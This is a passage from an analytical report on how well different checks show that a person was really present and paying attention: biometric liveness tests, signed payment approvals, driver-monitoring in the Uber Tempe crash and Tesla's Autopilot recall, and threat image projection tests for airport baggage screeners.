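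The 7% limit is stricter than the 15% in NIST's draft. Meier, commenting for the liveness company FaceTec, objected to the 15% figure and to the draft's lack of any reference to the ISO standard. But 7% is still high for a single barrier. An attacker with ten tries, each with an independent 7% chance of success, would have a 52% chance of getting in. A passing result can also rest on little evidence. A laboratory that tried one kind of mask 42 times without success could be 95% confident that the true rate for that mask was below 7%, but it would have learned nothing about other kinds of masks.

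A successful face scan doesn't show that the person meant to approve anything. In its volume on authentication, NIST notes that a phone's front camera can easily capture a face while the owner is using the phone for something else, so it also requires an explicit action, such as tapping a button.

### Fake video that never passes in front of the camera

All of these tests assume that the camera is filming a physical object, even if only a photograph. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds false video directly into the system. *NIST 800-63-4 raises the bar on digital identity assurance*, an article by NHIMG, points out that a system can be good at detecting copies shown to the camera and still accept synthetic video.

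Deepfakes, realistic fake images or videos made with AI, can be used in either kind of attack. If an attacker plays one on a screen in front of the camera, the screen's glow or flatness may reveal it, but injected video has no such traces. Active checks also lose much of their value, because software can animate a face in real time and make it turn its head on request. The defence therefore needs evidence that the video came from a real camera on a device nobody has tampered with, as well as a check that the face looks alive.

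NIST's 2025 guidelines added requirements for detecting injection attacks. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*, the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services against the guidelines, has since added the requirements to its criteria.

Test results so far don't justify treating a liveness check as conclusive. A news summary published alongside Biometric Update's *Navigating the crossroads of identity* described the effectiveness of liveness detection in RIVR, a US Department of Homeland Security testing programme, as "highly variable". A company's use of a liveness check is therefore weak evidence that a person was there, unless the company also says which product it used and how that product performed.

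Suppliers' own announcements are more encouraging. iProov (2025) reported that its product had passed an accredited laboratory's test against deepfakes and other forged media, at the "high" level of a European specification for injection attacks. Passing the test is better evidence than an untested claim, but it doesn't establish the product's error rate. The laboratory finished the test in September 2025, and video generators have improved since then.

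### The right person, approving unread

Suppose none of these attacks takes place. Anna has 60 requests in her queue. For each one, she looks into the camera, touches the key and moves on without reading the request. Every check passes because the challenge is fresh, the signed data contain the right amount and payee, and the living person in front of the camera is Anna.

Evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Anna signs a sound request whether or not she reads it, so her signature is no evidence that she read it. Her signature on a bad request is evidence that she didn't. If she catches 80% of the bad requests she reads, she signs 20% of those and 100% of the ones she doesn't read, so her signature on a bad request is five times as likely if she didn't read it.

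Better designs for signed approvals don't change this, because they improve the record of what the person was shown.

| Type of record | What the person signs | What it proves if they read nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WebAuthn approval | A random challenge | Someone touched the key |
| Secure Payment Confirmation | The payee and amount | The browser displayed them |
| AP2, human present | The finished order and payment | The trusted surface displayed them |
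| AP2, human absent | Limits on a later purchase | The trusted surface displayed the limits |

Promoters of these designs sometimes overstate what a signature proves. W3C writes in its description of Secure Payment Confirmation that by checking the signature, the bank knows that the user "has consented to the transaction". But W3C's WebAuthn standard defines consent to include reading and understanding, and the bank can't know whether the user did either.

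AP2's developers are continuing to standardise it in working groups of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that helped to create passkeys. According to the Universal Commerce Protocol blog's *Agent Payments Protocol*, Mastercard has contributed a second proposal, Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. A signature on a customer's instructions may settle who pays when a purchase goes wrong, since the customer can hardly deny having signed, and it may help a company to meet a legal duty to keep records. But whoever designs the format, the signature can serve both purposes even if nobody paid attention.

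Signatures can, however, make other evidence of attention more reliable. If the server sends a document and the challenge together, and Anna couldn't have seen the document earlier, she can't have spent longer reading it than the time her signature took to arrive. A company could also run a planted test by adding a payment to the wrong supplier to her queue, while making sure that no money can leave. If she signs it with verification on, the company has good evidence that Anna herself, rather than a colleague who had borrowed her password, missed the error.

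## Car drivers: from hands on the wheel to eyes on the road

A driver who supervises a self-steering car has to watch the road whenever the car is moving and take over within seconds if it makes a mistake. The driver has nothing to approve or sign. Carmakers first used the steering wheel to check on drivers and now increasingly use cameras, as some railways do in train cabs. Unlike a steering wheel, a camera can show that a driver is looking away, but it gives much weaker evidence that a driver who faces the road is paying attention to it.

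### Tempe: a camera that nobody was checking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the system, and to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the employee, and published the timings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

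| Seconds before impact | The car and the pedestrian | The operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 6 | The car is doing about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, but the system takes her for a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a bend as the pedestrian enters the next lane | Looking down |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would stop the car in time | Looking down |
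| 1.2 | The system recognises an imminent collision but holds off braking for a second | Looking down |
| About 1 | The system is still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The car is doing 39 mph | Starts to steer |

Uber had designed the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms. The system gave no alert when the delay began, because Uber relied on the operator to see the danger herself.

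The NTSB accepts that even an attentive driver might not have noticed the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, since drivers in a bend don't usually scan beyond their own lane. But the street lights were adequate and nothing blocked the view. It concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

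The operator had often looked down before the final glance. She spent almost 11 of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads (34%) looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road, about 23 minutes before the crash. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which was part of her job. The tablet's log showed that she had not touched it during that period, and streaming records showed that her account had been playing a television show for the whole trip. Without the other records, her explanation would have been hard to disprove, because the tablet and the phone were both in the centre of the car.

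Uber could have discovered this behaviour earlier, since the camera had been recording all along. Its managers said they spot-checked the videos infrequently, usually after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

Those 18 cases are weak evidence of how common phone use was. Uber recorded only the checks that found a violation, so nobody can tell whether the 18 came from 20 checks or 2,000. Most checks also followed a report, so they were not a fair sample of operators.

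The operator in Tempe had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode without a reprimand, and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. But investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had ever looked at a video of her driving. Her record therefore doesn't show that she paid attention, because it would have been the same if she had watched television on every trip.

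She was also alone in the car. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. It then gave the driver a tablet that made note-taking simpler and removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB regarded the second person as a backup observer whose presence reminded the driver of her role.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put the second person back in the car and installed a new camera system. If the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. European law limits how employers can monitor workers in this way.

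A car can also have protection that doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Uber's modified Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off in self-driving mode because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

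### What a steering wheel can detect

Private drivers have no supervisor, so the car has to check on them itself. The older method uses a sensor in the steering column that measures torque, or turning force:

torque = force on the rim × distance from the centre of the wheel

A hand that pulls on the steering wheel's rim with a force of 2 newtons, 0.18 metres from the centre, produces a torque of 0.36 newton-metres. If the sensor registers too little torque for too long, the car prompts the driver to hold the wheel.

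This method makes errors in both directions. If two hands pull down equally hard on opposite sides of the wheel, their torques cancel out and the sensor reads zero, even though the driver is holding the wheel properly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, saw many such false alarms in a 2024 study. The 14 people in the study received 3,858 attention warnings while driving a Tesla, about half of them when they had at least one hand on the wheel.

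The opposite error is more dangerous. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a message, and the sensor can't distinguish a hand from anything else that pulls on the rim. In 2018, a company sold a substitute for the hand called the Autopilot Buddy, a $199 magnetic ring that clipped to a Tesla's steering wheel. Autoblog (2018) explained that it worked by adding a little pressure and torque, and its seller marketed it as a "nag reduction device".

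The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered the seller to end marketing and distribution and to certify within ten days that it had done so, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Autopilot ‘Nag Reduction Device’ Targeted by U.S. Agency* (2018). NHTSA's deputy administrator said in the agency's *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018) that a product "intended to circumvent motor vehicle safety and driver attentiveness is unacceptable".

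An order against one seller can take a product off the market, but a car that relies on torque alone still can't distinguish a clip from a hand, or an attentive driver from one who is asleep with a hand hooked over the rim.

### The Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car in front. It is a Level 2 system, which means the car can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. NHTSA spent years investigating whether Autopilot did enough to make sure drivers supervised it.

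NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) analyses 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It excludes 489, for example because there was too little data, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. It sorts the remaining 467 into three groups.

| Type of crash | Number |
| --- | --- |
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle, with enough time for an attentive driver to respond | 211 |
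| The Tesla left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 |
| The Tesla left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |

The 211 frontal crashes are the best evidence of inattention, because an attentive driver would have had time to avoid them or make them less severe. This evidence doesn't depend on how well the car monitors its driver. Misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a "weak driver engagement system" with automation that let drivers hand over a great deal of control.

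These figures cover only crashes, so they can't show how often Autopilot drivers stop paying attention. They also don't show that Autopilot drivers crash more often than others, because that comparison would require the miles driven with and without Autopilot.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all of those it had sold in the US. Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's findings about driver monitoring but agreed to add more warnings. The recall was a software update with five parts:

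- an option to switch on Autopilot with one pull of the lever instead of two, so that drivers would be less confused about which functions were active
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and other traffic controls when the car is not on a highway
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches on Autopilot
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- larger warning text, placed higher on the screen in two models

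The suspension is the most interesting of these, because it uses a driver's record over many trips. A driver who has ignored several warnings probably has a habit, rather than a momentary lapse. But the suspension depends on the same sensors as the warnings, so it can't affect a driver whose inattention the sensors miss.

Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), gives the reasons. The agency already knew of 20 crashes in cars that had the update. In its own tests with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The one-pull option was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change the setting even while driving.

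The covered-camera test is better evidence than the 20 crashes. Two million cars will have some crashes in any five months, and 20 could be better or worse than before. The test directly compared the old and new checks under one condition, and showed that a driver who blocked the camera would get a warning no sooner with the new check than with the old one.

NHTSA also asked Tesla for weekly counts of its hands-on-wheel warnings. These counts would be hard to interpret on their own, because a fall could mean that drivers had become more attentive, that they had learned to satisfy the sensor, or that the software had become more lenient. According to the letter, Tesla had already changed the sensitivity of one of the new checks and the period over which it measured attention, so counts from before and after that change would not be comparable.

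By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it measures only how many cars received the software, and would be just as high if the update had no effect on drivers' attention.

Some drivers still appear to sleep at the wheel. In September 2026, US Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the transport secretary about 43 videos, collected by NBC News, that seemed to show drivers asleep in moving Teslas. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reported that 17 of the videos were from 2026. Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera blocked, or with drivers wearing sunglasses or hats to interfere with it.

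The videos suggest that the safeguards can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often. People film a sleeping driver because it is shocking, and they rarely film one whom an alarm has woken. Tesla says that Autopilot and its more capable system, Full Self-Driving, require "fully attentive" drivers.

An outsider may not be able to check how well the safeguards work. Popa (2026) reported in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that Europe had already approved Full Self-Driving based on a safety file that Tesla asked to keep sealed.

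### How a camera monitors a driver

Driver-monitoring cameras usually sit on the steering column, near the mirror or beside the instruments. Many use infrared light, which drivers can't see and which works at night. A typical system repeats these steps many times a second.

1. It finds the face and marks points on it, such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose.
2. It calculates the head pose, meaning how far the head is turned, nodded and tilted.
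3. It estimates the direction of gaze from the position of the pupils, often with the help of the reflection of the infrared light in the eye.
4. It compares that direction with a map of the cabin to decide which zone the driver is looking at, such as the road, a mirror or the driver's lap.
5. It measures the gap between the eyelids. A common measure of drowsiness is the share of time for which the eyes are at least 80% closed, which separates long closures from ordinary blinks.
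6. It times how long the gaze has been away from the road or the eyes have been shut, and gives a warning when the time passes a threshold.
7. If the driver doesn't respond, it makes the warnings stronger, for example by adding a sound or a vibration. Some cars then slow down and stop, and some lock the driver out of the automated system for a while.

When sunglasses hide a driver's eyes, the system may have to rely on head pose, which works poorly if the driver glances at a phone without moving their head.

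The thresholds come partly from law. The EU has required distraction warnings in new car models since July 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. Under Delegated Regulation 2023/2590, the car must warn a driver who keeps looking down and away from the road for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for six seconds at speeds between 20 and 50 km/h. UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that steer and control speed under the driver's supervision, requires the car to prompt a driver who looks away to look back at the road after five seconds at most.

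In the Tempe crash, the Uber car was travelling at about 70 km/h, so the EU limit would have triggered a warning about 2.5 seconds before impact. To avoid the crash, the operator would have had only half a second to look up, understand the danger and brake fully. That is probably too little, though braking slightly later would still have reduced the impact speed. A warning after five seconds would have come at about the moment the operator looked up anyway.

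Either rule might have helped more by acting earlier in the trip. The 26.5-second look down would have triggered both. But 16 of the operator's 23 looks down in the last three minutes lasted less than three seconds and would have triggered neither, because the timer restarts whenever the driver looks up. A driver can therefore miss much of what happens on the road without ever exceeding the limit.

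A system can account for short glances away from the road by adding them up. Euro NCAP, which rates car safety in Europe, tests whether a system reacts when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within 30. The operator in Tempe looked down for 34% of the time, an average of just over 10 seconds in every 30.

EU law also bars these warning systems from continuously recording the driver or passing the data to third parties, and requires them to delete the data after processing. This protects drivers' privacy, but it means the camera leaves no record of glances like the one investigators had in Tempe, so it can't show a court afterwards that the driver was watching.

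### Rating the safeguards

In March 2024 IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards in partly automated cars, not of how well the cars drove. Its testers checked whether each system detected that the driver was looking away, had their face covered or didn't have their hands free to take the wheel. They also measured how quickly and in how many ways the car warned the driver, and what it did if the driver never responded. Among other things, they also tested whether the system changed lanes without the driver's agreement and whether it would work with the seat belt unfastened.

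None of the 14 systems was rated "good", the highest of four ratings. One, Lexus's Teammate with Advanced Drive, was rated "acceptable", two were "marginal", and 11 were "poor", including both of Tesla's.

This is a good way to test a monitoring system because the testers chose when to look away, so they could tell when the system had missed a lapse. A carmaker's own log of warnings contains only the lapses that the system noticed. The method resembles a planted test, except that it tests the monitor rather than the driver. But all the lapses were visible, such as a turned head or hands off the wheel. IIHS did not try to measure whether the systems could detect daydreaming, which a tester can't do on command.

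### Looking without seeing

A well-known medical study showed that people can look straight at something without seeing it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, small lumps that can be a sign of cancer. The experimenters had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan.

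Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report the gorilla. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

These radiologists were searching hard for something small and round. A gorilla doesn't belong in a lung scan, so the result doesn't mean that they would have missed a large tumour. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, a failure to see something in plain view because attention is on something else. A reviewer relying on a gaze log would have been right to conclude that all 12 were making an effort, but wrong to conclude that they had seen the gorilla.

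A driver who is watching the car ahead may look toward an unexpected pedestrian at the roadside without noticing them, and the camera will still record the driver's eyes as on the road.

Mind wandering is a different problem, because the driver's attention has left the road altogether. *Mind Wandering Behind the Wheel* (He, Becic and colleagues, 2011) found that people in a driving simulator looked from side to side less when their minds had wandered. But this average difference can't reliably show whether a particular driver's mind has wandered, because drivers also look from side to side less on an empty motorway or when following another car closely, and some people always do it less than others.

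False alarms make it even harder to warn drivers when their minds wander. Suppose a system checked once a minute whether the driver's mind was on the road, and wrongly classified an attentive driver as distracted 5% of the time. That driver would get three false alarms an hour, and would probably start to ignore them. It is much easier to warn about long looks away from the road, because attentive drivers rarely look away for long.

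### Whether monitoring prevents crashes

Warnings change what drivers do. In the IIHS study of 14 Tesla drivers, fewer warnings escalated as the drivers gained experience, because they responded sooner. The drivers may have become more alert, or they may have learned how little they had to do to silence a warning, as train drivers do with a vigilance alarm.

Evidence on crashes is scarcer. IIHS and its sister organisation, which analyses insurance claims, reported in 2024 that they had found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. In April 2026, according to Claims Journal, the NTSB said that hands-free driving systems do not improve safety. Neither finding separates the effect of monitoring drivers from that of the automation. A camera could prevent some crashes while the automation causes others by encouraging drivers to relax.

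To measure the effect of monitoring, researchers would have to compare crashes per mile in cars that differ only in how they monitor the driver. The Autopilot recall came close to creating these conditions, because two million cars received stricter checks at different times. In May 2024 NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage driven on Autopilot with and without the update, which this comparison requires.

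The comparison would still have two weaknesses. Owners who install updates late may drive differently from those who install them at once. Tesla also released separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes, so the crash rate might fall even if better monitoring had no effect. This second problem is smaller for frontal crashes in which an attentive driver would have had time to respond, so a fall in those crashes would be the best sign that the new checks had worked.

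## Airport X-ray screening: planting fake threats

Threat image projection (TIP) tests the attention of airport baggage screeners by adding pictures of guns, knives and bombs to the X-rays of real passengers' bags. An attentive screener should find these, and the system records whether they report them. This comes closer to measuring what someone notices than a car camera does, since the camera can show that a driver faced the road but not that they saw the pedestrian on it. Airports have used TIP for more than 20 years, so there is unusually good evidence on how well planted tests work and how many it takes to learn anything about one person.

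### From stored picture to logged result

In cabin baggage screening, a test runs as follows.

1. The system picks an X-ray picture of a threat from a stored library.
2. It merges the picture into the X-ray of a real bag, at a random position.
3. The screener inspects the image and presses a button if they suspect a threat.
4. A message tells the screener whether there was a fake, and whether they caught or missed it.
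5. If the screener caught a fake, the system removes it and the screener inspects the same bag again. If they pressed the button and there was no fake, staff search the bag or test it for traces of explosives.
6. The system stores the result under the screener's user ID.

Airports usually add fake threats to the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of bags. The fakes exist only on the screen, so missing one puts nobody in danger. Adding them also makes threats less rare, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

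The rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which Britain kept after leaving the EU. A message must appear whenever a screener catches a fake, misses one, or presses the button when there was none. Until the message appears, there must be no sign that a fake is coming or present. Screeners must log in individually, the system must be able to store their results for at least 12 months, and only authorised people may have access to the settings.

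Hold baggage allows a different method. Its screeners often sit in a separate room and never see the bags, so the system can show them a complete X-ray of a bag that isn't there. Experts can prepare these images in advance and discard any that look wrong. In the cabin baggage lane, the screener can see the real bags and would notice an X-ray that matched none of them.

### What follows from a low score

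A screener's score is normally their hit rate, the share of fakes they caught. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/103* (European Commission, 2019) requires every screener's performance to be evaluated every six months. The screener must receive the result, and it must shape their later training. The rule sets no pass mark. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that at many airports, based on EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass an image test before they can screen bags again.

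The retraining criteria also cover how often a screener presses the button when there is no fake, according to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), the newsletter of a Swiss company that sells software for analysing these scores. The software can omit the rating of anyone who has seen too few fakes, which is sensible because a good screener can score badly on a small sample. If the pass mark were 80%, a screener who catches 85% of fakes in the long run would score below it about 17% of the time when tested on 20 fakes, and about 7% of the time when tested on 100.

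### How many fakes a score needs

The largest study of the method is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). It covers 1,199,838 planted images that 728 cabin baggage screeners saw at one European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. The system planted fakes in 2.9% of bags.

They first asked how consistent the scores were. Some fakes are much harder than others, and each screener gets a different random selection, so a screener may score well through luck. In the standard model, a score is the sum of the person's true ability and random error. Reliability is the share of the variation between people's scores that comes from true differences:

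reliability = variance of true ability ÷ variance of observed scores

A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in screeners' hit rates is real and 30% is noise. To estimate reliability, Buser and colleagues randomly split each screener's fakes into two halves, calculated a hit rate for each half, and measured how closely the two hit rates agreed across all screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

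A longer test is more reliable because the luck evens out. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The formula fitted the airport's data well. About 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average hit rate was below 90%. Solving the formula for k shows how many more an airport needs to reach a higher target:

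k = target × (1 − r) ÷ (r × (1 − target))

For a target of 0.8, k is 0.8 × 0.3 ÷ (0.7 × 0.2) = 1.71, so the airport needs about 171 fakes. For 0.9, k is 3.86. The screeners saw an average of 345 fakes per half-year, or about 13 a week. The times in the last column are based on that rate.

| Reliability | Fakes per screener | Bags inspected, at 2.9% | Time at this airport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
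| 0.7 | 100 | 3,450 | 8 weeks |
| 0.8 | 171 | 5,900 | 13 weeks |
| 0.9 | 386 | 13,300 | 29 weeks |

Textbooks on testing accept a reliability of 0.7 for comparing groups or for a first impression. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Many airport scores don't reach that. In the last six months of the study, a quarter of the screeners saw fewer than 100 fakes, often because they also worked on other systems.

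The fakes had also become less informative by then. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 fakes in the first half-year and 189 in the last. Reaching 0.8 would have taken 324 in the last half-year, and 82% of screeners saw fewer than that. The random error had shrunk, but the average hit rate had risen above 90%, so most screeners were close to the maximum and differed little from one another. They may have become better at finding threats, or they may have come to recognize the pictures, since the airport was replacing only about 10% of them a year. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

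An earlier study had found the same problem. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, followed 333 cabin baggage screeners for seven months with the standard picture library of the time. Nearly all the screeners scored very high, so the scores couldn't identify the ones who needed help, and reliability never exceeded 0.58. The study also followed 74 hold baggage screeners who saw a harder set, in which each of 64 bombs appeared in eight bags of varying difficulty. Reliability for this group exceeded 0.9 after six months. The hold system also used complete prepared images, which removes some of the luck, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

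### A person over weeks, not one decision

Reliability describes how well the scores rank screeners against each other, but an airport may only want to know whether one screener catches more than 90% of fakes. A screener whose true hit rate is exactly 90% would catch n fakes in a row with probability 0.9^n, which is 5.2% for 28 fakes and 4.7% for 29. So 29 fakes, all caught, is the smallest test that can rule out a true rate of 90% or less at the usual 5% level. If 2.9% of bags contain a fake, this takes 1,000 bags.

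Good screeners will often fail a test that requires catching 29 fakes in a row. One who catches 95% of fakes has only a 23% chance of passing. If the airport allows one miss, it needs 46 fakes. To show that a screener catches more than 99%, the airport needs 299 catches in a row, which would take more than five months.

All this evidence is about the screener's average over weeks or months. If a real gun gets through, an investigator can't tell from a score of 90% whether the screener was paying attention to that bag. A screener could get that score by always being attentive and missing one threat in ten because it is hard to see, or by catching everything for nine-tenths of each shift and daydreaming for the rest.

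The timing of the misses could in principle distinguish these two screeners. But 13 fakes a week is fewer than three per working day, so a screener who daydreamed for ten minutes would usually not be shown a fake in that time. A catch is good evidence that the screener was paying attention to that one bag, and weaker evidence about the bags just before and after it. The log contains no test result for the 97% of bags that had no fake.

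Planted tests therefore complement signed approvals, which tie a person to one particular decision.

### Do the scores predict the detection of real weapons?

A consistent score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting computer-made pictures. To check this, Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through security. They used only tests in which the item was in cabin baggage. After each test, the quality control team recorded whether the screener had found the item and rated how difficult it had been.

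The analysis covered 1,184 covert tests of 468 screeners, who found the item in 79% of the tests. (Elsewhere the paper gives the number of tests as 1,194, as does an earlier version of the work, Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*.)

The odds of finding the item were 1.46 times as high for each standard deviation increase in a screener's TIP score. (The paper's text gives 1.48, but 1.46 fits the coefficient in its results table.) Given the average detection rate of 79%, a screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation above average would have about an 85% chance of finding the item, and one whose score was one standard deviation below average would have about a 72% chance.

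That difference is useful, but how well the item was hidden mattered much more. In the same model, an average screener's chance of finding a gun at one of the checkpoints was 82% in the easiest group of tests and 35% in the hardest. Hindsight may explain part of this gap, because the team reviewed the difficulty ratings after it knew the results, and an item that a colleague has just missed may look harder.

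The TIP score for each covert test came from the half-year before it and the half-year after it. The study therefore shows that the two measures go together, which is what it was designed to test, but not that an airport could have predicted the result from past scores alone. Screeners might also have improved on both measures after failing a covert test and discussing it with the team.

Other evidence is more limited. Buser and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Mitroff and colleagues that found a moderate correlation of 0.31 between TIP scores and covert test results in one dataset and none in another. Much of the research also comes from one group of researchers. Schwaninger co-wrote all the studies of planted images described so far except Mitroff's, and he and one of his three co-authors on the 2025 study are affiliated with CASRA. They declared no competing interests and openly discuss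 the method's faults in their papers, but a replication by people with no connection to the software would still be valuable.

Covert tests can't replace planted images, because screeners in the analysis averaged only 2.5 covert tests each over four years, far too few to judge an individual. They are useful for checking planted-image results across a whole workforce. They also cover parts of the job that planted images don't, such as searching bags by hand and patting passengers down.

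Buser and colleagues give another reason to keep using real items. A screener who meets threats only as planted images may come to assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it contained no fake. Relaxing then is dangerous, because the screener has just seen something suspicious that may be real. Occasional real items remind staff of that possibility.

### Fakes that look fake

A planted test stops working if the person being tested can recognise it. Some screeners told researchers that they had caught fakes because the images looked artificial. A screener who relies on that cue could score well on the tests and still miss real weapons, whose images don't look artificial.

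In a 2022 study, Riz à Porta and colleagues interviewed nine screeners about what gave the fakes away, then asked 51 others to rate 600 planted images from their own airport. In 17% of the images, the threat seemed to pass through another object, as when a bomb was embedded in the solid heel of a shoe. In 15%, it lay at an odd angle to everything around it. In all, 24% of the images had at least one of these two flaws. The scene was unlikely in 26%, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. About a third of the images had at least one of these three problems.

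These ratings probably overstate how often a screener at work would notice something odd. The raters knew that every image contained a fake and could press a button to put a frame around it. None of the nine screeners interviewed had noticed a giveaway outside the picture, such as a short delay while the computer merged the images.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) then tested whether these flaws made fakes easier to catch. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, they gave 83 other screeners a simulated shift with the same 600 images, mixed with many harmless ones. Threats that appeared to pass through other objects were no easier to find, perhaps because a screener has to notice the threat before noticing that its position is impossible. Threats at an odd angle were easier to find, probably because screeners notice a tilted object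 immediately.

Odd angles made the fake threats only slightly easier to catch overall. According to the paper's model, the miss rate for oddly angled threats would rise by 6.5 percentage points if they were properly aligned. Only about one image in six had this flaw, so fixing it would raise the overall miss rate by about 1.1 points, from 11.7% to 12.8%. Screeners at this airport caught 88% of the fakes, so they can't have been relying on odd angles alone.

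A less obvious but more damaging flaw was that the system often put fakes into nearly empty bags or among loose items in a tray, where almost anyone would see them. When the researchers excluded images with little clutter, the hit rate fell by about 10 percentage points. Someone trying to smuggle a bomb would probably choose a full bag, so the normal score overstates how well screeners would detect one. Buser and colleagues likewise found that screeners caught a higher share of fakes than of real items in covert tests. A screener who scores 90% on planted images probably catches fewer than 90% of real weapons.

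Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest planting more of the fakes in cluttered bags, which would make them harder to spot and more convincing. Among images of at least medium complexity, only 6% were too easy or unconvincing. Buser and colleagues recommend watching the average hit rate and replacing the easiest images when it approaches 90%.

### Rewards, penalties and knowing about the test

Screeners know that their airport uses TIP, but the measure still works because they don't know which bags contain a fake. If they can't tell fakes from real threats, they can do well on the fakes only by looking properly at every bag. Knowing that any bag may be a test also gives them a reason to do so.

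When screeners know they are being tested, they can make a special effort for an hour. In a study with Oslo Airport, CASRA had screeners inspect simulated X-rays for 60 minutes, either continuously or with two breaks. Neither group's hit rate fell during the hour. But an earlier study using planted images at real checkpoints found that hit rates began to decline after ten minutes when the workload was high. Buser reports that hit rates also fell over time under a high workload in a four-month field trial. CASRA acknowledges that its participants may have been more motivated because they knew it was a test, and that they worked in quieter conditions and came from a different airport.

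An announced test can therefore show what a screener is able to do, while planted images show how the screener usually performs. EU law now allows greater reliance on announced tests. Screeners who operate X-ray equipment must renew their certificate at least every three years, and the 2019 rules required both an image test and an on-the-job evaluation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025), which has applied to certification since January 2026, lets national authorities accept a practical test instead of the on-the-job evaluation. The image test remains compulsory, and the regulation did not change the rule on half-yearly evaluations.

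Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their TIP scores. Buser and colleagues mention this practice but did not measure its effect. Incentives may well make screeners more careful, but they also give screeners a reason to memorise the pictures in the library, look for oddly angled objects, or press the button at the slightest doubt.

The last of these raises the hit rate without improving skill. In Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin baggage study, individual screeners pressed the button on anywhere from 0% to 19% of the bags without a fake. An airport can't treat all these presses as false alarms, because a screener may have spotted an oversized bottle of liquid, or even a real weapon. The hold baggage system solved this by also planting harmless bags. Half its prepared images contained no bomb, so any alarm on one of them was known to be false.

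With both rates, an airport can calculate a screener's sensitivity, d′. That measure assumes that the impressions made by sound and bad items scatter equally around their averages. Buser's thesis found that this doesn't hold for X-rays, where bags with threats vary more than bags without. She recommends a variant written d-a, which allows for unequal scatter:

d-a = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × (z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate))

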